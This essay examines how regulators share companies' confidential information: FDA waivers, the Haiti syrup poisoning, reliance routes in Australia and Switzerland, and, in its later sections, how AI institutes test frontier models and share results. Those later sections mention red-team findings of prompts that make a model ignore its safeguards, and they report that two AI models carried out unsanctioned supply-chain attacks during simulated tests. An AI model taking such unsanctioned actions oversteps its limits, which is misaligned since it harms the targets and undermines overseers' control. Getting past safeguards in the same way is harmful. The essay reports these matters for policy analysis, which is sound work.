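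Companies can also agree in part, by limiting who receives the information or what those people may do with it. In 1995, FDA acknowledged that some firms had asked for additional safeguards and that foreign officials had accepted them. FDA compared these safeguards with proposals from three commenters, who wanted written assurance that nobody with access worked for or advised a drug manufacturer and that each person was bound to secrecy. They also wanted any further release to require consent from both FDA and the company. FDA thought such terms unnecessary and declined to write them into the rule. But foreign officials had accepted the firms' earlier requests, which suggests that a company with a specific concern should raise it before refusing.

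FDA resisted demands for redaction more strongly. Four commenters in 1995 suggested that companies should be able to remove information from records before FDA sent them abroad, decide whether FDA sent them at all, or receive a summary of what it had sent. FDA objected that purged records would be less useful and that foreign governments would start withholding information in return. On sharing with US states, it added that a company suspected of fraud could remove the evidence. These are good reasons to deny companies a general right to edit FDA's files, but they matter less when FDA is asking for permission, because a company can then leave its manufacturing process out of its consent letter.

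Companies can refuse quietly by not applying, as with joint advice from EMA and FDA. Sponsors have complained about the timing of that advice, but officials argued that recent data did not support the complaints, according to Pink Sheet. If the officials are right, some companies are staying away because of an outdated reputation, which better publicity could fix, though it would not help with companies that fear a leak.

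### When earlier sales outweigh a leak

An invented example shows why the same company might sign for one country and refuse for another. Suppose Tarnwick is deciding whether to let FDA share its complete velnorimab file with a foreign regulator. It expects the waiver to bring approval there forward by three months. It also thinks there is a 0.5% chance that sharing the file will lead to a leak, which would cost it $2 billion because rivals could copy its cell-growing process. The average cost of that risk is $10 million.

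| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per month | $20 million | $0.2 million |
| Three months' earlier sales | $60 million | $0.6 million |
| Average cost of the leak risk | $10 million | $10 million |
| Result of signing | $50 million gain | $9.4 million loss |
| Chance of a leak at which gain and cost are equal | 3% | 0.03% |

On these figures, Tarnwick should sign for the large market and refuse for the small one. It would break even by signing in a country with sales of about $3.3 million a month.

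The cost is the same in both columns because a leaked process is equally useful to a rival wherever it leaked, while the gain depends on the one country that receives the file. The gap between expected cost and gain grows with the number of small countries. If Tarnwick signed for 20 of them, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of a leak, it would gain $12 million in earlier sales. The chance of at least one leak would be about 9.5%, and the expected cost would be roughly $190 million. A company could therefore leave out small countries even if it thought none of their regulators was especially careless.

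Yet companies do sign for small markets, as Gilead did for lenacapavir. Signing can easily be worthwhile for a generic's maker. If a leak would cost the maker only $20 million, a 0.5% chance of one means an expected loss of $0.1 million, less than the $0.6 million gained in the small market. Companies that sign for new drugs may think a leak is much less likely than 0.5%, or may want something other than sales, such as the goodwill of governments and donors.

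Nobody has measured the chance of a leak. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.5%, FDA would need about 600 exchanges without a leak, and it would have to be sure of detecting any that happened. When FDA gave its reassurance in 1995, it did not say how many exchanges had taken place.

The calculation also attributes all of the risk to the waiver, but the foreign regulator usually already holds Tarnwick's own application, which contains much of the same information. Only the additional risk from FDA's copy and reviews should count against signing. If that risk were 0.05%, the average cost would fall to $1 million, and the small market would be only slightly unattractive. Refusing also wouldn't remove every risk, since FDA can sometimes share trial results without consent.

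Other omissions make signing look better than it is. The gain is measured in sales, not profit. If Tarnwick kept 60 cents of each dollar, the gain in the large market would be $36 million, and the break-even point would rise to about $5.6 million a month. The three months saved may not be due to the waiver either, because much of the time saved in programmes like Orbis comes from filing earlier. The $10 million loss is an average, and Tarnwick would actually lose either nothing or $2 billion. A large company could absorb a $2 billion loss, but a company with one important product might not survive it.

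The table also leaves out the risk that one regulator's doubts will spread to another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that FDA's concerns about the liver will add six months to the foreign review. In the large market, this would cost Tarnwick $12 million on average, slightly more than the $10 million average cost of a leak. In the small market, it would cost only $0.12 million. So a company might worry most about leaks when it deals with small countries and about the spread of doubts when it deals with large ones, though no survey has tested this.

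This calculation leaves out patients. Those in the small country would wait three more months for velnorimab to protect a secret that is valuable almost entirely in other markets. Tarnwick could still help them by signing a letter that covers the trial results but not the cell-growing process. If a leak of the trial results alone would cost $50 million, a 0.5% chance of a leak would cost $0.25 million on average. Signing would then be profitable even in the small market, as long as the regulator could still save three months using a file without the manufacturing section.

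## What happens when there is no waiver

In a well-documented case from Haiti, FDA held back information that another health body urgently needed. Between November 1995 and June 1996, doctors there diagnosed acute kidney failure in 86 children, most of them aged five or under. The likely cause was an acetaminophen (paracetamol) syrup made with glycerin that contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in some antifreeze. A joint investigation by Haiti's health ministry, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) began on 14 June 1996, according to CDC's early account, *Fatalities Associated with Ingestion of Diethylene Glycol-Contaminated Glycerin*.

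### The report PAHO could not have

FDA helped the Haitian government by inspecting the company that made the syrup and testing samples. Its inspection report contained some confidential commercial information. When PAHO asked for the report, FDA could not supply that information, because its rule let it share such information with foreign governments but not with international organisations. PAHO got the information only after FDA learned that others had already made it public. In the preamble to its 2000 rule, FDA said that nearly 90 children had died. It added that the numbers of dead and sick were still rising during the investigation, and that officials did not know for certain where the contamination came from or whether it had reached other medicines.

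The obstacle was a gap in FDA's own rule. FDA could have sent the report to Haiti's health ministry on public-health grounds if the ministry had promised to keep it secret, but the ministry could not then have passed it to PAHO without further permission. FDA does not say whether anyone asked the manufacturer for permission, so the case does not show a company refusing to sign in order to hide bad news. FDA also does not say how long PAHO waited, who published the information or whether anyone died because of the delay.

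FDA's first attempt to close the gap, proposed in 1998, covered only international organisations that help to harmonise standards, and critics doubted that PAHO was one of them. FDA answered that PAHO did have that role, but conceded that in Haiti it had been coordinating public health work instead. The final rule covers both kinds of work. If the same thing happened today, FDA could send PAHO everything except trade secrets without asking the manufacturer, once it had the usual promises of secrecy.

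Contaminated medicines have continued to kill patients since then. *WHO, UN report uncovers supply chain weaknesses that contributed to patient deaths* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes a study of eight such cases, beginning with Haiti and including four recent ones.

### What a redacted report leaves out

Without a waiver, FDA can often black out a company's secrets and send the rest. Suppose FDA's reviewers wrote this about velnorimab:

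> Nine of 412 patients on velnorimab had signs of liver damage, compared with one of 408 on placebo. Eight of the nine had received vials made after Tarnwick cut a filtration step from six hours to two. We recommend approval if Tarnwick restores the six-hour step.

If Tarnwick agreed to share its trial results but not its process, a foreign regulator would receive:

> Nine of 412 patients on velnorimab had signs of liver damage, compared with one of 408 on placebo. Eight of the nine had received vials made after Tarnwick ██████████. We recommend approval if Tarnwick ██████████.

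The foreign regulator now knows that a change in manufacturing may have harmed patients, but not which change, so it cannot tell whether the vials on sale in its own country are affected. If Tarnwick had refused to share anything, FDA would probably have removed the numbers as well, and the foreign regulator would have learned little more than that FDA would approve the drug on some condition.

The National Academies describe the same problem in their 2020 study's chapter on obstacles to reliance. A regulator needs to understand what happened, what the other agency concluded and what evidence it used. If redaction removes too much of this, the regulator often has to do its own full assessment or inspection. The National Academies say that FDA has traditionally shared only heavily redacted reports, and that foreign partners who wanted to rely on its inspections could not. They cite only one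 source for this account of FDA, from 2017, and do not estimate how many inspections other regulators repeated as a result.

Regulators sometimes redact more than they need to, partly to limit their own liability. The National Academies point out that fear of theft is not a good reason to redact information the company has already given to the receiving regulator. If Swissmedic already has Tarnwick's description of the filtration step, redacting it from FDA's report protects nothing and only keeps Swissmedic from seeing what FDA thought about it.

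Four former senior FDA officials, including Lumpkin and Hamburg, went further in *Science* in 2022. They argued that FDA uses the term "trade secret" too broadly, applying it to large amounts of data on manufacturing and on how a drug behaves in the body. They wanted FDA to remove only personal information and trade secrets as the law narrowly defines them. FDA already sends some redacted documents to WHO, which uses scarce staff to condense them into a form it can pass on. The officials said the redactions make it difficult or impossible for poorly funded regulators to rely on FDA's work. They know FDA from the inside, but they were arguing for reform. Lumpkin also sat on the National Academies committee, so the two sources are not fully independent.

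The committee recommended that regulators be free to share their reports with one another essentially unredacted, leaving out only personal information. It asked the US Congress in particular to consider giving FDA this power for inspection reports, and asked companies to encourage regulators to redact less. It also wanted governments to reconsider whether the present limits on sharing still serve public health. The committee suggested that companies could authorise the sharing of full reports on particular products where two regulators have no confidentiality arrangement. That would not work at FDA, which needs the foreign agency to promise confidentiality even when the company has authorised the sharing.

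### How Australia and Switzerland reward full reports

A regulator can also ask the company for the foreign report. No waiver is needed, because the company is handing over its own secrets. Australia and Switzerland do this for medicines that another trusted regulator has already approved, and both offer the company something in return.

Under TGA's current criteria, a company using Australia's faster route must supply assessment reports that are "un-redacted and complete", including the questions put to advisory committees and the committees' deliberations. The National Academies' study describes the same requirement in 2018, when TGA accepted reports from six regulators. TGA has since added Japan's. If the application relies on a supplier's drug master file, the supplier sends TGA the reports on the restricted part directly, so Tarnwick would not have to see its supplier's recipe.

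The Australian route also makes it hard for a company to hide setbacks in other countries. A company cannot use the route if any country has ever refused, deferred or delayed the application, or if the company has withdrawn it anywhere. TGA requires full details of any such event because, it says, it wants to find contentious applications that need a deeper look. Ordinary questions from a regulator during a review do not count as such events. A company could still get through by making a false declaration to TGA, but that is a much bigger step than declining to sign a waiver.

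Switzerland was more flexible when the National Academies looked at it. Under the rules of early 2019, Swissmedic accepted redacted reports, but it took significantly longer to review those applications and often charged the company a higher fee. The review takes longer because the reviewers have to work out what the redacted passages might have contained, which they can do because Swissmedic also receives the full file that the foreign regulator approved.

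It is less certain that the 2019 terms for redacted reports still apply. Swissmedic's current answers to companies' questions, *Fragen und Antworten Art. 13 HMG* (2026), do not mention redacted reports. Its *Changes to the Guidance document Authorisation human medicinal product* (2026) announced a revision in March that clarified the wording without changing what companies must submit, so this revision, at least, did not abolish the terms.

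If a company switches to the reliance route partway through a Swiss review and Swissmedic can rely on the foreign results, the company's standard fees fall by 60%. If the application doesn't meet the conditions for reliance, the company can respond or withdraw; otherwise, Swissmedic reviews it in the ordinary way. Swissmedic's *Changes to the guidance document Time limits for authorisation applications* (2026) also cut 195 days from the reliance route for medicines with known ingredients and no innovation.

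Velnorimab is a new substance, so it could use the Swiss route only if it treated a rare disease, had rare-disease status from Switzerland and from either EMA or FDA, and had EMA or FDA approval. Even if it qualified, Tarnwick's supplier might not be allowed to submit its confidential nutrient recipe directly to Swissmedic. When one company asked whether a third party could submit confidential parts of the file, such as the composition of a cell-culture medium, Swissmedic said no, except for the restricted part of a drug master file. The supplier has put its recipe in a master file at FDA, but it is unclear whether Swissmedic would accept a file on a nutrient mix under this exception. If it did not, Tarnwick would have to persuade the supplier to reveal the recipe or give up the faster route.

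Swissmedic also limits the effect of a foreign regulator's doubts. If the regulator raised major objections but then approved the drug, Swissmedic assumes that the company resolved them. But it announced in 2024 that it usually imposes any conditions that the foreign regulator set and the company has not yet met. A company with a good answer to an objection therefore has less to fear from a full report than a company whose problem remains.

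The Swiss approach of 2019 seems better suited to a company with one real secret to protect, since the company could redact a paragraph and pay for the extra work. Australia's approach gives the regulator more assurance that nothing important is missing. Neither the TGA nor Swissmedic gives figures to show which approach brings in more complete reports.

When companies pass on a regulator's reports, the regulator can lose track of who has them. In a question-and-answer document published by EFPIA, EMA said it would welcome periodic notices of which authorities had received its reports, partly so that it could anticipate their questions. EMA also told companies that only its final report reflects its final opinion, whereas TGA asks for the surrounding correspondence too. A bigger limitation is that these incentives work only on a company that wants an approval, and the company that made the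 Haitian syrup was not asking PAHO for anything.

### Full inspection reports for Europe

The 2017 commitment between FDA and European regulators removed the need for a company's consent to share inspection reports. According to PharmTech, EMA said at the time that the two sides could now share full reports, which their earlier agreements, dating back to 2003, had not allowed. EMA expected regulators to spend less time on factories that their counterparts had already checked and more on riskier ones.

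Under the text of the commitment that FDA publishes, the European side must ask for the trade secrets and FDA decides whether to send them. EMA may pass other non-public information to a national regulator in the European Union, but it may pass on trade secrets only if that regulator has its own arrangement with FDA.

Protection is weaker under European law on public access to documents. EMA and the Commission promise to rely in good faith on any exception that lets them refuse a request for FDA's information. But they can protect it only as far as those exceptions allow, and the EU's Court of Justice decides their scope. If an FDA inspection report describes a company's process, whether that process stays confidential therefore depends partly on how European judges interpret the law, even though the company never agreed to send the report to Europe.

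The commitment's effects are hard to measure. The inspection agreement it supports became fully operational in July 2019, and the National Academies thought it too recent to evaluate. At that point, the United States and the EU relied on each other only for inspections inside their own territories. Yet about half of the 75 warning letters that FDA sent between 2018 and 2019 went to drug manufacturers in China and India. The agreement allowed the two sides to rely on each other's inspections in those two countries as well, but they had not started doing so.

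Progress with other countries was slow. Lumpkin and colleagues write that it took 25 years and several acts of legislation before FDA could share trade secrets with EMA. By 2022, FDA had extended the sharing of full inspection reports only to the United Kingdom, which had previously been covered as an EU member. FDA has since certified Swissmedic. The four former officials want FDA to publish each year how many requests for information it receives from other regulators and how many it meets. Those figures would make it easy to check whether the 2017 commitment has changed much in practice.

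### Sharing in an emergency

During the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA authorised many products for emergency use but published only its authorisation letters and fact sheets for doctors and patients. Lumpkin and colleagues say that regulators in poorer countries badly wanted the full assessments and inspection reports. Without them, these regulators could not confirm that a shipment was the version FDA had authorised, rather than one from a factory FDA had never assessed.

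EMA and WHO let assessors from several other countries join their deliberations before a product was authorised, and shared their reports with African regulators in real time. By March 2022, the 54 African countries had granted 277 initial authorisations to vaccines on WHO's emergency list, or about five per country. The great majority relied on EMA's decisions.

The more successful system also used company consent, which WHO obtained for every COVAX country with one signature on its pandemic form. Its success therefore doesn't show that FDA should have ignored companies' wishes. FDA's biggest difficulty was probably that it had confidentiality commitments with only a few counterparts, most of them in richer countries. It could not have used its public-health ground to send confidential files to a regulator that had not promised to protect them. The four former officials urged FDA to accept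 such commitments quickly from the many countries that lacked them.

FDA has given few details about the times it shared a company's information without consent. In 2000 it gave one example of when that would make sense. FDA can give a foreign government confidential details of a real medicine to help it identify fakes, which the medicine's maker would probably welcome.

The National Academies describe a case, taken from the federal auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, that is closer to the harder kind of emergency. FDA's office in India learned that fraudulent drug ingredients made there had led to a death in another country. Its staff learned the results of the local government's inspection and confirmed that the company had broken manufacturing standards. FDA then put the company and an affiliate on import alert, which allows it to stop their products at the US border. A sensible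 system would not have made this exchange depend on the company's permission.

### Hiding bad news and losing candour

Critics of requiring consent can argue that it gives a veto to the companies regulators should trust least. A company that knows of a danger may lose a market by signing a waiver, so it has more reason to refuse than a company with a file that shows no problems. Supporters can reply that a company that cannot control where its information goes may tell its own regulator less. It might answer questions more narrowly or avoid putting an early worry in writing.

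There is some evidence for the first argument. After the deaths in Haiti, FDA tried to trace the poisoned glycerin to its maker in China. A *Houston Chronicle* report, reposted by China Digital Times, says that requests for help were ignored and business records were withheld or destroyed. Although this was not a refused waiver, it is a fair guide to how much help to expect from people who may be to blame for children's deaths. FDA refused to make consent compulsory because of a similar suspicion of companies at fault.

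Still, neither Haiti nor the pandemic shows a company's refusal keeping a safety warning from a foreign regulator. FDA's rule caused the delay in Haiti, and missing commitments caused much of the harm in the pandemic. A company's veto is also strong only for manufacturing secrets, because FDA can share other confidential information without consent on public-health grounds.

The argument about candour is weaker. A drug company must submit its trial data to get an approval, and inspectors can look at its factory, so companies have limited room to hold back. The 2017 commitment would be a good test, because it took away companies' control over some of their most valuable secrets. A researcher could compare how fully companies answered FDA inspectors before and after it. But the National Academies found very little data on the effects of such arrangements, so a modest loss of candour could easily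 have gone unnoticed. The worry is more reasonable where companies volunteer information. In joint scientific advice, for example, a company chooses which questions to ask and could leave out an awkward one.

Leaks would strengthen the case for consent, because a company whose secret had leaked abroad would have good reason to disclose less next time. The National Academies accept that fears of theft sometimes have a basis, but give no example in that passage. Confidential information did become public in Haiti, though not through FDA. Companies have slight protection against leaks by international organisations, despite the organisations' immunity. FDA noted in 2000 that an employee who deliberately leaked a file might not be acting in an official capacity, and so might lose immunity. It cited a 1978 case in which a US court allowed United Nations employees to be prosecuted for espionage.

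On balance, the evidence favours sharing without consent when patients may be in danger, but gives no strong reason to stop requiring consent for routine reviews. Concealment is most dangerous when a product is harming people, and investigators then depend least on the company's candour because they can test samples and demand records. In a routine review, a refusal mostly takes up more of the second regulator's time, and Australia and Switzerland have found ways to shift some of that burden to the company.

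US law already comes close to this for some countries. If FDA had good reason to think Tarnwick's shortened filtration step was seriously harming patients, it could tell Swissmedic about the step without Tarnwick's consent, because the Commissioner has certified Swissmedic. If Kenya's regulator had promised secrecy but had no certification, FDA could tell it about the liver damage but would need Tarnwick's signature to explain the cause. Kenya's regulator would probably find it harder than Swissmedic to work out the cause alone.

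## What AI developers have agreed to about sharing test results

No AI developer appears to have published anything like Tarnwick's letter, which let a regulator send confidential information to a named foreign authority. Developers let AI institutes test their models, often before release, but the full agreements do not appear to be public. Most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, which describe the testing but give few of the agreements' terms.

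Suppose a fictional developer, Wexcombe, lets CAISI test a model before its release. CAISI finds that the model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and that a certain series of prompts reliably gets it to ignore its safeguards. The UK institute then asks CAISI for the score, the prompts and the transcripts, which record everything the model did during the tests. The score might embarrass Wexcombe, but anyone who got hold of the prompts could misuse the model until Wexcombe fixed the weakness. The public record mostly leaves open whether CAISI could send any of this to the UK institute without asking Wexcombe.

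### Agreements between developers and AI institutes

The first US agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The companies and the institute would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks.

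NIST added that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". No other announcement about a developer agreement comes as close to describing a term on foreign sharing. British staff would need to know something about a model's test results to help write useful feedback on it, so Anthropic and OpenAI probably expected some results to reach the UK. But NIST was describing the institute's plan, which may not have matched a clause the companies signed. NIST did not say whether either company had to approve what British staff saw.

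CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that it can measure what the models can do without those restrictions. Results from these tests are more sensitive than results from tests of the public version because they can describe dangerous abilities that ordinary users cannot access.

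NIST was fairly open about sharing inside the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Wexcombe should therefore expect people outside CAISI to see its results. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If CAISI's findings on Wexcombe's model were classified, the UK institute would presumably need the US government's approval to see them, even if Wexcombe had no objection.

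NIST said nothing about foreign governments. It said the agreements support "information-sharing", but the benefits it listed were voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition. It gave no terms on confidentiality or publishing results.

The 2024 agreements are also a poor guide to the current terms. According to the May announcement, CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships", presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect instructions from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan to prepare feedback with the UK may still be in place, but NIST did not repeat it.

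Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and the UK institute, and announced them together. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and CAISI will develop ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. With the UK institute, Microsoft will study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts. The British notice, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is only a few sentences long and covers the same subjects. Neither document includes terms on confidentiality, publishing results or passing them to another government.

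| Agreement | Full text public? | Confidentiality terms announced | Publication terms announced | Foreign partners mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Apparently not | None | None | UK institute, for feedback to the companies |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Apparently not | None | None | None |
| UK institute with Microsoft, May 2026 | Apparently not | None | None | Other AI institutes, in general terms |

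The agreements almost certainly include terms that the announcements leave out. A developer would be very unlikely to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed without a written promise of secrecy. We can only guess whether such a promise forbids sharing with an allied government, allows it, or requires permission each time.

Microsoft can also deal with other governments directly. It says it is pursuing research and evaluation with other AI institutes, and it supports the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the institutes work on testing methods. It has a separate memorandum with IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. According to TechNode Global, the memorandum covers sharing information on AI safety and a policy for trusted access to the most advanced models. If a developer tells each government the same things, the governments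 have less to pass to one another. But a developer can't share a weakness that an institute discovers until the institute reports it back. In the invented case, CAISI would know about the prompts before Wexcombe did.

### What governments have promised each other

The United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models, along with technical research. They would also explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

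Commerce did not mention developers' consent. It hardly needed to for the joint test, because a government can try out a public model much as any customer can. It is less clear whether sharing information about capabilities and risks would cover Wexcombe's unpublished score or only general findings about what the latest models can do.

The UK institute's one-line summary went further, describing a "landmark agreement" under which the institutes would test models jointly, exchange staff and insights, and "share model access". That phrase could mean that the UK institute may use an unreleased model that a developer had given only to the US institute, or just that each institute would help the other get access from the developer. The second reading seems more likely, since a memorandum between two governments would not normally release either from a promise it had made to a company.

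The UK signed a similar memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that the two countries' institutes will share research findings and information on the capabilities of advanced models, and work together on good testing practice. It also mentions staff exchanges, but not developers' consent. Exchanges could matter as much as formal transfers of files, because an Australian researcher who spent six months in London might learn a lot about unpublished results without any document leaving the building. The FDA has a detailed rule for visiting scientists, but the British government announced no equivalent.

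Five weeks later, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI, which Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* describes as an agreement to strengthen cooperation on research, testing and international standards. The UK institute also has older partnerships with Canada's institute and with Inria, a French research institute. These agreements show that governments want to work together on testing. They are weak evidence that governments exchange developers' confidential results, because governments could cooperate by sharing only methods and general findings.

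### Tests that the US and UK ran together

The April memorandum had committed the two institutes only to a joint test of a public model. In late 2024 they went further and evaluated two models before deployment, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI published accounts of these tests on 19 November and 18 December.

Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly agreed to British involvement, because early access was voluntary. This is an inference from how the testing worked, not a published term. The companies may have given each institute access separately or let one share its access or results with the other. Only the second arrangement would resemble a waiver. Even then, permission to test one model jointly would not show that the American institute could send the British institute everything it later learned about another model.

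By September 2025, the institutes were working together on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI worked with both companies to find security problems in their systems, and that it carried out its research and evaluations with the UK institute. Both companies published blog posts about improvements they made as a result.

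This work involved the most sensitive material that Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have given a foreign government. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AISI thanks both companies for in-depth access that included "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Such details are sensitive because a safeguard is easier to defeat if you know exactly how it works.

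The UK institute says the companies gave it this access. By that account, the companies did the sharing, much as drug companies do in EMA's OPEN framework, and CAISI did not need permission to pass the details on. The two institutes presumably also compared the weaknesses they found, which would be closer to the exchange Wexcombe might worry about. Neither institute has described any rules for that comparison. In return, the companies got the chance to fix the weaknesses before an attacker used them.

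UK AISI and CAISI continued their joint work in July 2026 by testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking tasks. They could probably have tested it without Moonshot's help, because it was already public. The assessment therefore shows that the institutes still cooperate closely, but not what American developers allow them to share.

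### The results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK institute published an evaluation of the model's hacking abilities the same month. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results, reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

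Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

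Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told reporters later that month that "many other countries are extremely interested in working with us". According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said they wanted to learn from the institute's work. She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners, and Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models in July. The international network of AI institutes met in Seoul that month to work on evaluation practice.

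Kendall did not say that any country had asked for unpublished results, or that Britain had supplied them. Her mention of lessons and best practice suggests that she meant testing methods. The main scores were public, so a French or Canadian official could read them without permission from Anthropic or the British government. The published figures do not include the full transcripts, which would show how the model got through the network.

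Anthropic's part in the case is also unclear from what the institute published. The company may have approved the scores before publication, checked the text for security problems or merely received a copy.

The UK institute has continued to publish findings that developers might have preferred to keep private. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. In October, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during an incident in the institute's own testing. Developers evidently do not block all unfavourable findings, either because they accept publication or because their agreements give them no veto.

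American practice may have moved the other way. On 26 June 2026, a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier AI models (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order. CAISI would still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

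The Kimi K3 assessment came out a month later, so any such instruction had at least one exception, for a Chinese model assessed jointly with the UK. But if CAISI now publishes little about American models, allied governments cannot look up its results as they could the British scores for Mythos Preview. They would have to ask CAISI privately, test the models themselves or go to the developer, so unpublished terms on sharing would matter much more.

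### Europe's rule for foreign regulators

Article 78 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is the clearest public rule on sending AI developers' secrets abroad, and it does not depend on their consent. Its first paragraph requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, this includes intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code.

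In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, paragraph 5 allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the foreign authority must be covered by a confidentiality arrangement. Paragraph 5 does not require anyone to ask the company.

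If the Commission obtained Wexcombe's transcripts under the Act and found signs of a serious danger, it could send the transcripts to a foreign regulator that met these conditions, even if Wexcombe objected. Within the EU, paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings across borders, so Wexcombe could not block those by claiming confidentiality either.

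It is less clear whether the Commission could send the transcripts to an AI institute. CAISI and the UK institute test models under voluntary agreements and do not approve them for sale, so on a strict reading they might not be regulatory authorities. A broader reading could include them because of the public work they do. The wording of paragraph 5 does not settle this, and no exchange under it appears to have become public.

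Article 78 also applies only to information that European authorities already have. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for failures of disclosure and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. If the criticism is right, European officials may struggle to get the transcripts, and they would then have little to send under paragraph 5.

### The American framework and the June export order

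On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label based on how good the model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests.

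A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

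The order has no provision on sharing results with foreign governments. It lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Any enforceable protection for Wexcombe would have to come from the framework, a separate agreement or existing trade secret law. Wexcombe's consent alone would also not entitle a British official to see the results of classified tests.

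The government can restrict a model without the developer's agreement. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The department relied on export-control law. The Harvard Law Review notes that the department's letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

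The department later let undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model.

This order covered the models, not their test results. It is unclear whether it interrupted any testing by the UK institute. But a foreign institute needs access to a model to test it, and an export order could block that access even if a developer such as Wexcombe were willing to provide it.

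OpenAI agreed that same month to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government. Protect Democracy says the agreement came from informal negotiation, without any public order. The executive order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence for new models, but critics think these events amounted to one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Lawfare also described a de facto licensing system in October 2026. If the critics are right, a developer's signature on a sharing agreement would be weaker evidence of willingness than a drug company's, because refusing might put the model's release at risk.

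Officials finished the framework by the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that America's allies were among those waiting to see the rules. The framework was supposed to detail the confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish it.

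Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents the group's argument that the public should know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law it rests on. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to release the text.

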